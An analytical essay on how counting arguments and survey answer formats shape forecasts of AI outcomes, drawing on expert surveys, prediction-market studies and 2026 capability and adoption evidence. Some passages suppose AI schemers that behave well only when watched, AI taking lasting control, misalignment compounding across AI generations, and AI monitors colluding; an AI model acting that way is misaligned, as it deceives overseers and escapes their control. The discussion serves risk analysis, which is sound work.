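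### Accepting one count and rejecting the other

The optimistic and pessimistic counting arguments have the same form, so an objection to the form applies to both. If the principle of indifference is invalid in general, as Belrose and Pope hold, it cannot support a moderate forecast any more than a forecast of doom. Someone who rejects the count of goals because developers don't pick goals at random has to explain why counting futures is justified, since people and companies don't pick futures at random either. A pessimist who rejects the count of moderate futures for this reason has to justify counting goals.

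It is still possible to accept one and reject the other, but only with a claim about the process that selects outcomes.

| What gets equal weight | Largest class | What the process would have to be like |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangements of matter | No people | Something pushes matter into an arbitrary state |
| Goals of a powerful AI | No room for people | Training leaves the goal to chance, and the AI can impose it on the world |
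| Models with a high reward | Schemers | SGD doesn't favour honest models over schemers |
| Detailed futures | Moderate outcomes | Nothing steers many parts of the future at once |

An optimist might argue that training on human data shapes an AI's goals, and that society has so many independent actors that nobody steers it. A pessimist might argue that training shapes behaviour but leaves goals open, and that one powerful AI could override everyone else. Both positions are consistent, but each depends more on its claims about how outcomes are produced than on counting them.

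Someone can even accept both counts at once by applying them to different situations. Let C mean that an AI gains lasting control of the world. Then

P(moderate) = P(C) × P(moderate given C) + P(not C) × P(moderate given not C).

Suppose a count of possible AI goals gives a moderate outcome a 1% chance if an AI takes control, and a count of mixed futures gives it an 80% chance if none does. The overall chance of a moderate outcome is then about 72% if the probability of an AI taking control is 10%, and about 9% if that probability is 90%. The forecast depends mostly on the probability of an AI taking control, which neither count provides.

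The strict counting arguments for extinction and for moderation conflict, because the two outcomes can't both be probable. The hazy versions are easier to combine, because there can be many ways for things to go badly and many ways for them to turn out moderately, and someone can give both possibilities substantive weight without contradiction. That may be enough for pessimists, since even a 10% chance of extinction would justify great caution. But it falls short of the conclusion of the argument for moderation, which is that a moderate outcome is probable.

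Some claims about the process are testable. If training leaves goals to chance, models trained the same way from different random starting parameters should end up with different goals and behave differently in situations unlike their training. If they behave alike, something in training determines their goals, though those goals might still be bad. But schemers with different goals would all behave well whenever they thought someone was watching, so researchers would also have to look inside the models or create situations in which pretending gains them nothing.

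Anyone arguing that AI outcomes will be moderate would have to show that no actor or shared cause can push most of the factors that matter in the same direction. If a single company's AI came to run much of the economy, there would be as many possible mixed futures as before, but one actor could now push most of those factors the same way.

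## How the answer options change forecasts of AI outcomes

A survey about the future of AI usually gives experts a list of outcome classes and asks them to divide 100% among the classes. Experiments since the 1970s show that people start near equal shares for the options they are given and then adjust too little. They are unknowingly doing something like the counting argument, so a middling forecast may partly reflect the survey's list of options rather than what the experts already believed.

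### Starting from equal shares

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked novices and experts to judge why a car might fail to start. Some saw a full list of causes, such as a dead battery. Others saw a shorter list with the missing causes folded into "all other causes". The probability of the missing causes should all have moved to that entry, but some of it went to the causes still listed. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, note that most researchers attribute this to people forgetting causes they can't see. Similarly, people who use a list of AI scenarios that ends in "other" are likely to give too little probability to the scenarios it leaves out.

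Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler turned this idea into support theory in 1994. In their theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and each description has a degree of support, s, which grows as more evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

People tend to judge an event more likely when its description spells out what it includes. In one study, students gave a 58% chance that a random death was from natural causes, but their figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

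Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found a result that memory does not explain. They asked how likely it was that a business school other than Wharton would top the next *Business Week* ranking. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford inside that one option did not raise its probability. Giving each school its own option did, even though everyone could see the same names in both cases. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), they suggest that a typical person starts by giving every option the same probability and then moves too little towards what they actually believe. A simple formula for this is

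judged probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × k/n,

where the event takes up k of the n options and w is the weight on equal shares. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this kind.

The wording of a question can change a forecast even when no options are listed. In 2003, Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some students for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, and the median answer was 30%. They asked others for the probability that the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday, and the median was 15%. The first wording suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hotter or it isn't), while the second suggests seven. In *Partition–Edit–Count*, Fox and Levav describe a similar habit with conditional probabilities. People divide the possibilities into interchangeable cases, cross out those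 that the information rules out, count the rest and report a ratio.

The effect has held up, though it now looks smaller. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans. The median for the Sunday question was 24% under the twofold wording and 15% under the sevenfold wording. For a weather event that covered five cases out of seven, the sevenfold wording gave the higher median, 71% against 60%, so it does not simply make people cautious. A question about which share price would rise most showed no clear difference, and neither did a choice between a safe payment and a bet. In 2003, 23% took the bet under one wording and 11% under the other, compared with 21% and 24% in the new study.

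### What knowledge and money change

Experts do this too, though less. Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study judgements of this kind, how many members the society would have in five years. One group saw five ranges with one above 1,000, and its median probability for more than 1,000 members was 12%. Another group saw five ranges with four above 1,000, and its median was 27%. By the formula, these members put a weight of 1/4 on an equal share for each range, and their actual belief was about 9%.

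A test on business students shows the role of knowledge more directly. Each student forecast where two stock indexes would stand at the end of the year, using four ranges for each. For the Jakarta index, which the median student claimed to know nothing about, the probability given to values of 4,000 or below was 25% when they formed one range and 75% when they were split into three. These figures exactly match an equal share for each of the four ranges, so w is 1. For the NASDAQ, where students rated their knowledge at 7 out of 10, the figures were 25% and 50%, so w is 1/2. Knowing more about the index halved the effect of splitting the range, but the split still doubled the students' estimate.

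The effect also persists when money is at stake. In 2013, Ulrich Sonnemann and three colleagues published a study of prediction markets, where people trade tickets that pay out if an event happens. If a ticket that pays $10 sells for $6.50, its price implies a 65% chance of the event. The Journalist's Resource's *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* describes a laboratory market with 192 traders. One group traded separate tickets on whether the temperature in Münster would be between 20 and 23.9 °C or at least 24 °C, and the prices implied chances of 35% and 50%, or 85% in total. Another group traded a single ticket covering both ranges, and its price implied 71%. On average, splitting a ticket raised the total implied probability by 27 percentage points for financial events, 23 for sports and 15 for weather. A game lasting several weeks, in which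 456 people bet on basketball and football, showed a similar pattern.

The study also looked at real-world markets. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, these included 153 markets on economic statistics, run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, and betting on 6.3 million racehorse starts. The economic markets predicted fairly well but leaned towards equal probabilities, and bettors gave long shots a higher chance in races with fewer horses. This evidence is weaker than the experimental evidence because nobody assigned horses to races at random, and a poor horse may have a better chance against fewer rivals.

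### The five-option question

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. It asks them to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) will exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The 2023 figures below come from the 2,704 answers in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2019 figures, which come from a separate survey by Zhang and colleagues.

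| Impact on humanity | Equal shares | Mean, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Median, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 23% | 10% | 20% |
| On balance good | 20% | 29% | 25% | 27% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 21% | 20% | 16% |
| On balance bad | 20% | 18% | 15% | 10% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 20% | 9% | 5% | 2% |

If "moderate" on this scale of value means only "more or less neutral", researchers gave it almost exactly 20%, which is an equal share among the five options. If it means the three middle options, they gave it 68% on average, compared with an equal share of 60%. So the same answers can be reported as experts doubting a moderate outcome or as experts expecting one.

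Pulling answers towards 20% hardly changes an option that people already put near 20%, so the formula gives little reason to think the neutral figure is an artefact. The pull mainly raises "extremely bad", the option furthest below its equal share. If w was 1/4, as for the decision analysts, the average underlying belief in an extremely bad outcome was about 5% rather than 9%, and belief in the three middle options was about 71% rather than 68%. The weight can't have been above 45%, because the pull alone would then have lifted "extremely bad" past the 9% that researchers gave it. With this list of options, starting from equal shares may therefore have made researchers look slightly less moderate than they were.

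That calculation assumes that respondents are pulled only towards giving each option an equal share. Some may use "more or less neutral" to mean "I don't know", which would inflate the middle option's share. AI Impacts offered the same five options in each survey, so we cannot tell from the answers how large either effect was.

There is better evidence that the format affected the extinction figures. Grace and colleagues also asked random subsets of respondents directly for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A direct question suggests two possibilities, so people should start nearer to 50% than to the 20% suggested by a list of five. Between 41% and 51% of respondents answered the direct questions with at least a 10% chance, compared with 38% for "extremely bad" on the five-option list. The direct answers were higher even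 though those questions did not ask people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would ever exist, which should have lowered them. But the wording also differed in other ways, so the number of options may not fully explain the difference.

One of the direct questions asked about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances of any kind. Another asked only about cases caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. The second event is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet 51% of respondents gave the narrower event at least a 10% chance, while 47% did so for the broader one. Support theory predicts this kind of reversal, because naming a cause brings reasons to mind. But the gap is less than two standard errors, so it could also be due to chance.

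The surveys are more useful for studying how questions affect answers than for learning what researchers believe now, since even the 2023 answers are three years old. The median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023, while the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in all three years. In an older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), experts gave about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad result. AI Impacts kept the answer options the same, so the options can't explain the changes between its surveys, though they may have affected the level each time.

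Forecasts also depend on who answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters that included many junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of the group gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, about twice the share among the AI Impacts researchers. The difference in who answered can explain this gap without any effect from the answer options.

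### Formats and scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions by experts and the public, tested a much larger change of format in 2023. When it asked for the probability of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and listed some familiar risks for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites this 750,000-fold difference as a reason to look closely at the wording of any such survey.

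No realistic change in the number of options could produce a gap like that. More likely, people answering in percentages rarely go below 1%, while those who see the odds of being struck by lightning have a reason to consider much smaller numbers. The test shows that many respondents had no stable estimate to report. It doesn't show which median is closer to what people believe, because the examples can also pull answers too far down.

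The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same experts repeatedly, divides AI progress by 2030 into three scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform much. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cancer treatments by itself. *Introducing LEAP* reports 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. "Moderate" describes the speed of progress, so a world with moderate progress could still turn out very well or very badly.

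The 49% for the moderate scenario, well above an equal share of 33%, is the panel's forecast of the share of panellists who will say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match. It is not the probability that the scenario will be the closest match. If every expert were certain that 49% of the panel would choose moderate, 28% slow and 23% rapid, they would all be certain that moderate would be the most popular choice, but the published figure would still be 49%. The institute later changed its report to describe the result as a share of panellists. Asking for the closest match also favours the moderate scenario, since a future with some features of both the slow and the rapid scenarios will often look most like the moderate one.

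In June 2026, the panel's eighth wave repeated a question from its first, on how AI will affect human society by 2040. This was the first time the Forecasting Research Institute had gathered updates on that question, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. As with the repeated five options, if the experts' answers change while the format stays fixed, the format can't have caused the change.

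### What an average can hide

A middling average can also come from people who disagree sharply. Suppose half the respondents to the five-option question give 90% to the worst option, half give 90% to the best, and everyone splits the remaining 10% equally among the other four. If the options are scored 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 from worst to best, the pessimists' forecasts average about 6 and the optimists' about 94, so the group's average is 50. The table compares this group with two others that have the same average score.

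| Respondents | Worst | Bad | Neutral | Good | Best | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed halves | 46.25% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 46.25% | 50 |
| Everyone gives equal shares | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50 |
| Everyone is sure of "neutral" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50 |

All three groups would look moderate to someone who saw only the score. In the first group, everyone thinks a neutral result is very unlikely, and nobody gives the worst outcome the average probability of 46%. Averaging each option separately reveals the split here, but it can hide other splits. If a different fifth of respondents were certain of each of the five options, every option would average 20%, the same as if every respondent had given each option 20%.

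The 2023 medians show that the researchers weren't split into five equal groups, each certain of a different outcome, because that would make the median zero for every option. At least half the researchers gave "more or less neutral" 20% or more. Grace and colleagues also found that 64% gave some probability to both extremes, and that 48% of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave extremely bad ones at least 5%. AI Impacts concluded that there were few confident optimists or pessimists. Confident answers still affect the average, though. The mean for "extremely good" is 23% and the median only 10%, so a minority must have given that option very high probabilities.

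Some evidence seems to show deeper division among experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two worldviews, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Among well-known researchers, Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun puts it at practically zero.

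But Field identified the worldviews from correlations between beliefs, and beliefs can be correlated even when many people hold moderate views. Respondents rated statements from 1 to 5. The standard deviation would be 2 if half had chosen 1 and half had chosen 5, and 1.4 if they had spread evenly over all five points. Ratings of the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated had a mean of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so many experts must have chosen something between 1 and 5. Only about a tenth of those invited took part, so experts as a whole could be more or less divided than the respondents.

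### Asking in more than one way

Averaging more answers cancels errors that differ from person to person, but it doesn't remove the influence of the answer options, because everyone who sees the same list is pulled in the same direction. The most direct remedy is to give different lists to randomly chosen groups. For example, AI Impacts could split "more or less neutral" into "slightly good" and "slightly bad" for half its respondents. The two parts should still add up to about 21% if the options have no influence, and to about 24% if w is 1/4. Researchers could then estimate w from the difference between the groups and correct the other figures, as long as the simple formula describes people well enough.

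Separate groups are also best for checking whether parts add up to the whole. AI Impacts sensibly requires each person's five answers to add up to 100%, but this means the total can't show a problem. Asking one group about extinction and another about each of its possible causes would be more informative, because researchers only found the Münster traders' mistake by comparing two groups.

With a continuous scale, the designer doesn't have to list classes of outcomes, but still has to choose the endpoints and units. A respondent might give a date or a number of survivors for each of several fixed probabilities. In a similar exercise with dates, AI Impacts found that researchers expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence in 17 years when it fixed the probability and asked for the year, but in 34 years when it fixed the years and asked for the probability. Using both formats at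 least shows how much the forecast depends on the format.

The formula suggests another method for numerical outcomes, which is to ask about two thresholds and subtract one answer from the other. Suppose people believe there is an 80% chance that more than 2 billion people survive and a 50% chance that more than 6 billion do, and therefore a 30% chance of a number in between. If w is 1/5 and a survey asks a yes-or-no question about the range from 2 to 6 billion, the pull towards 50% raises the answer to 34%. If it asks about the two thresholds separately, the answers are 74% and 50%. Each includes 10 percentage points from the pull, which cancel in the subtraction and leave a difference of 24 points. Dividing that by 1 − w, or 4/5, recovers the 30%. This last step needs an estimate of w, which the split lists could supply.

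*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that even when people give a range instead of a single probability, their lower and upper estimates depend on how the possible outcomes are divided.

None of these methods addresses the disagreement that an average can hide. The simplest remedy is to publish the individual answers. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) did this for the 2022 survey, using one column per respondent to show how that person divided the 100% among the outcomes. Readers can then see whether a moderate average comes from people who expect a moderate future or from two groups who expect opposite ones.

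## Evidence for moderate outcomes that does not rest on counting

An expert who expects a moderate future may be reasoning from causes rather than from a count of possible futures. The usual ones are that people adopt technology slowly, that institutions adapt to it, that many parties have to compromise, and that AI abilities are uneven. People who expect an extreme future cite other causes.

### Forces that pull towards the middle

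In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products on them, and adopting those products. They expect each to move at its own speed and the large economic effects to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still have large effects.

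Narayanan's slides list what slows each stage. One obstacle is that a product has to be reliable as well as capable. If an AI gets each step of a ten-step job right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole job right only about 35% of the time. Firms may also have to reorganise. Factories that switched to electric power gained little until their owners rearranged the machines and the work to suit it.

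Slow adoption gives people time to correct mistakes before they spread, but it also delays the benefits, so it holds back both very bad and very good outcomes. The extra time helps only if people use it. Suppose a technology causes h units of new harm each year, while laws, insurers and engineers remove a share c of the existing harm each year. If h stays constant, the total settles at h/c, which is 40 units when h is 10 and c is a quarter. If h instead doubles every year, the total eventually doubles every year too, whatever the value of c.

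Institutions kept up with the dangers of fire. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, notes that by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including on better materials and detection. In this account, safety comes from changing the surroundings rather than putting guardrails on matches. Nielsen worries that AI could speed up the discovery of new threats while defences still develop only as fast as institutions act.

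The blogger Lovre, in *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, expects the future to remain a compromise among many stakeholders. Because they can block one another's plans but cannot impose their own, the world will stay away from anybody's ideal and from most people's nightmares. Lovre also considers near-worthless futures less likely because alignment may be fairly easy, people may be able to trade with AIs, and weaker AIs will have changed the world, probably making it more resilient, before any AI can take over. Near-best futures also become less likely if, as Lovre expects, humanity does not pursue very ambitious moral goals such as coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI carries out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

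Lovre also thinks an AI can be a superhuman mathematician without being superhuman at much else. An AI that can prove theorems but cannot run a factory still needs people, so people keep some bargaining power. That power could be temporary, because an AI's weak skills can improve and AIs with different strengths can work together.

These mechanisms make outcomes moderate by different measures. Slow adoption keeps life close to what it is now, compromise keeps the value of the outcome between the extremes, and uneven abilities preserve some human control. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing what they see as the median outcome, without giving probabilities, and that they do not know what comes after it. Someone could accept their whole account of the next few decades and still expect an extreme future later.

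### Forces that push towards the extremes

Slow adoption matters less if the decisive changes happen inside AI companies. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a median of ten years between AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread similarly. But Alexander gives a median of only four years between AI that could do 90% of those jobs and AI that clearly surpasses the best human minds in nine out of ten fields. Offices could still be installing the older systems when much more capable ones exist, and the newer systems might handle their own installation.

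The main reason to expect such speed is feedback in AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. Suppose each gain in capability leads to a further gain g times as large. If g is 0.8, the gains shrink and add up to five times the first one. If g is 1.2, each gain is larger than the last until chips or something else runs out. Nobody has measured g well enough to say whether it is above or below 1.

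Loss of control could work in a similar way. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) considers AIs that help build and align their successors, and finds it hard to believe that their misalignment would stay exactly level. If each generation is 10% less misaligned than the one before, the level after 20 generations is 12% of the original. If each is 10% more misaligned, it is 6.7 times the original. Barak is optimistic that companies can make misalignment shrink. As of July 2026, Barak's impression was that when models failed, they misread a task or pursued it in a harmful way, but did not secretly work towards a separate goal. While that holds, one AI can monitor another without the two colluding. Barak does not rule out that more capable models will scheme.

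Concentration of power would remove the conditions for compromise. Barak warns that a government that replaces officials with AI systems has staff who will not leak, blow the whistle or resign when told to go after its opponents. Such concentration would be extreme in terms of who holds control, but not necessarily in how good or bad the outcome is. Alexander guesses that things would probably go fine in most cases even after a successful coup, because a secure ruler in a world of plenty has little reason to be brutal apart from sadism.

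Barak's list of bad futures also includes misuse of AI by terrorists or criminals and a shift of world power towards authoritarian states. Barak thinks the most likely bad future on the list is a "hot mess" with no single cause. In one example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the building of data centres. Scarce computing power then goes to the richest clients, a terrorist attack leads the government to restrict new models, and two rival powers race in secret until one strikes first. This example has many separate factors and nobody in control, the conditions that were supposed to produce a moderate result. The factors don't cancel out because each setback makes the next more likely. Barak still thinks a good outcome is more likely than not.

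### Near-best or near-worthless

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) examines Dichotomy, the claim that the value of the future will almost certainly be either close to zero or very high, and that nothing people do can move it out of those two ranges. If Dichotomy is true, a future of middling value is very unlikely, even if firms adopt AI slowly.

One argument is that any civilisation good enough to survive will drift towards the best form. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. Another argument is that value has a fairly low upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. But badness seems to have no matching limit, so futures with a lot of suffering could have any negative value.

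The argument Forethought take most seriously is that the best use of resources may be over a thousand times better than almost all other likely uses. A civilisation that missed it would then achieve almost none of the value it could have. The evidence is thin and mixed, and Forethought remain agnostic. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

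Even if the best use of resources is far better than any other, different groups may divide the resources among themselves. If groups that pursue the best use control 30% of the resources, the future gets about 30% of the possible value, even though the other uses are nearly worthless. Compromise can therefore produce a moderate outcome where putting all resources to a single use would usually produce an extreme one.

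The number of groups matters too. If ten equal groups each have an independent 30% chance of finding and pursuing the best use, the share of value achieved averages 30%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. With 10,000 groups, the standard deviation is half a point, so a result near 30% is practically certain. But if all the groups inherit the same moral mistake from the AI systems that advise them, the share is zero however many groups there are. A defender of a weaker Dichotomy can add that most of the arrangements likely to become permanent would lose more than nine-tenths of the possible value.

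Forethought also argue from uncertainty. Someone who gives Dichotomy a 50% chance, and otherwise spreads probability evenly between zero and the best possible value, puts 40% on futures that achieve between 10% and 90% of that value. Forethought note that this changes if the best futures would be a thousand times better if Dichotomy is true than if it is false. Every future in which Dichotomy is false would then fall in the bottom thousandth of a shared scale, and the forecast would have two peaks again. Forethought see no good reason to think the stakes differ in that way. Their arguments make it hard to be confident in a two-peaked forecast, but they fit a flat forecast as well as a moderate one.

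### Base rates from earlier technologies

People who expect moderation often point out that earlier technologies led neither to paradise nor to extinction. Those technologies include successes such as electricity, but also asbestos, leaded petrol, the pesticide DDT and the ozone-destroying gases called CFCs. Nielsen notes that the inventors of these last four meant to help humanity, and that millions suffered. Governments eventually restricted all four, which supports the claim that institutions adapt, but they often had decades to do it.

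Nuclear weapons are weaker evidence for moderate outcomes, because an outcome that looks moderate in the historical record may have depended on luck. In 1946 physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it could not. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would stay inert. Nielsen is glad that the mistake was about the lithium and not about the atmosphere. On at least two later occasions, a single person's decision prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange.

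No technology has caused human extinction, but this is at most weak evidence that past technologies carried a low risk of it. If ten technologies had each carried a 10% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving all ten would have been 35%, compared with 99% if each risk had been 0.1%. Survival therefore appears to favour the lower risk by almost three to one. On one view, it favours neither, because anyone who does this calculation must live in a world that survived, whichever risk was real. Philosophers disagree about whether to make that correction, but even without it, three to one is weak evidence. Near misses are more informative, because people live to record them.

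A hundred survived technologies would count for more than ten, but most inventions had no way of ending humanity. Nielsen thinks that the great powers could not have threatened human existence in 1900 and plausibly could by 1960, so the relevant record is short. Nielsen also asks whether the world can go another 81 years without using nuclear weapons in war, as it has since 1945. By Laplace's rule of succession, after n years without an event the probability of m more is

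(n + 1) / (n + m + 1),

which is about 50% for another 81 years and 8% for another thousand.

Not everyone agrees that AI belongs in this class. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that adoption is slow where safety matters, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. The most important difference for a base rate is that AI might take over the research that improves it, which electricity could not do. Narayanan and Kapoor's later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* stresses how poorly people predict social effects. "AI psychosis", a harm linked to chatbots that flatter their users, surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had feared did not happen. This is a reason to distrust detailed forecasts, whether of disaster or of a mild future.

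### The evidence from 2026

Narayanan's slides pair each stage of a technology with a way to measure it. Benchmarks track methods, surveys track early adoption, and economic statistics track the deeper changes that follow. In 2026, benchmarks moved much faster than the other two measures.

Recent tests suggest that AI abilities are improving rapidly but unevenly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best public models managed about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Progress on tasks that require judgement is slower. Newsroom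 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also cautions that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are hard to check.

One surprise in such data can mislead. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, although the harder tasks make the two difficult to compare.

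The most direct evidence about feedback is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of one leading AI company. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

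Davidson concluded that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, but became only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still occur later.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with the work that AI does inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace, so real work would lag the benchmarks by about that long if both improved at the same rate. Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would lengthen the delay and strengthen the case for slow change.

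Business adoption depends on who is asked and how:

- In Census Bureau figures that Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports, the share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026.
- Large firms are ahead. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculates 41% for those with at least 250 employees and 21% for those with five to nine.
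- By the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service in September.
- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms use AI. The executives' own use averaged 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years.

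National statistics show no clear break either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that US output per hour grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure because it annualises the three-month change, which is noisier.

### What the starting count does to the evidence

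Bayes' rule says how far evidence like this should move a forecast:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the result will be extreme, divided by its probability if the result will not be. For the ten yes-or-no questions, an extreme result means all the answers are good or all are bad. The prior probability of an extreme result is 2/1,024 if every combination of answers gets equal weight, and 2/11 if every number of good answers gets equal weight.

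| Likelihood ratio | Extreme result, from 2/1,024 | Extreme result, from 2/11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 4.5 | 0.9% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 69% |
| 100 | 16% | 96% |
| 511 | 50% | 99% |

Two forecasters can agree about every fact and still reach very different conclusions if one of them starts by treating all combinations as equally likely. If both see evidence that is ten times more likely under an extreme outcome than under a moderate one, that forecaster will put the probability of an extreme outcome at about 2%, while the other will put it at 69%. To reach even odds, the first would need evidence 511 times more likely under an extreme outcome, and the second would need evidence only 4.5 times more likely.

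Much of the 2026 evidence is probably about as likely on the way to a moderate outcome as on the way to an extreme one, which gives it a likelihood ratio near 1. Narayanan and Kapoor expect methods to improve faster than firms adopt them, so rapid benchmark gains need not surprise them. Alexander's most likely scenario has AI doing more than half of jobs only by the late 2030s, so ordinary productivity growth in 2026 is consistent with it. METR's finding about feedback is more useful. A forecaster who thinks that finding is four times as likely on the way to an extreme outcome should raise the probability of such an outcome from 2/11 to 47%, or from 2/1,024 to only 0.8%, depending on the prior. Mowshowitz and Davidson both comment on the METR study, so they add analysis but no independent evidence, and it would be a mistake to multiply the odds by four again for each.

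The low prior is also fragile, because it assumes that no answer is informative about any other, and few people are certain of that. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance to the weighting behind the low prior and a 10% chance to the one behind 2/11 starts with a prior of 2.0%, ten times higher. The evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten then raises the probability to 17% instead of 1.9%.

### Observations that would separate the two views

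The most useful observations are those that the two views predict differently. The thresholds below are rough.

| What to watch | Favours moderation | Favours an extreme | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress for a given amount of computing power | Steady or slowing | Still accelerating | End of 2027 |
| Length of real tasks that AI completes inside AI companies | Falls further behind benchmarks | Catches up with them | End of 2027 |
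| US productivity growth | Near 2% a year, even with half of firms using AI | Above 5% for two years running | About 2030 |
| Control of the most capable systems | Several rivals, with effective public oversight | One developer or government with a growing lead | About 2030 |

Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full automation of AI research less than a year away, so the end of 2027 is a fair date for checking that prediction. METR's trend implies a time horizon of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027. Reaching that on benchmarks alone would resolve little, so the criteria in the table are about real work.

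The dates for the economy follow from current trends. The Census share is rising by about eight percentage points a year, which would bring it to half of businesses in late 2029. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by only 1.4% over three years, so a much larger gain by 2029 would be evidence against slow change. New Census figures may be harder to compare with earlier ones. Willison reports that since 19 October 2026 the Census survey has asked businesses about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI because of an executive order.

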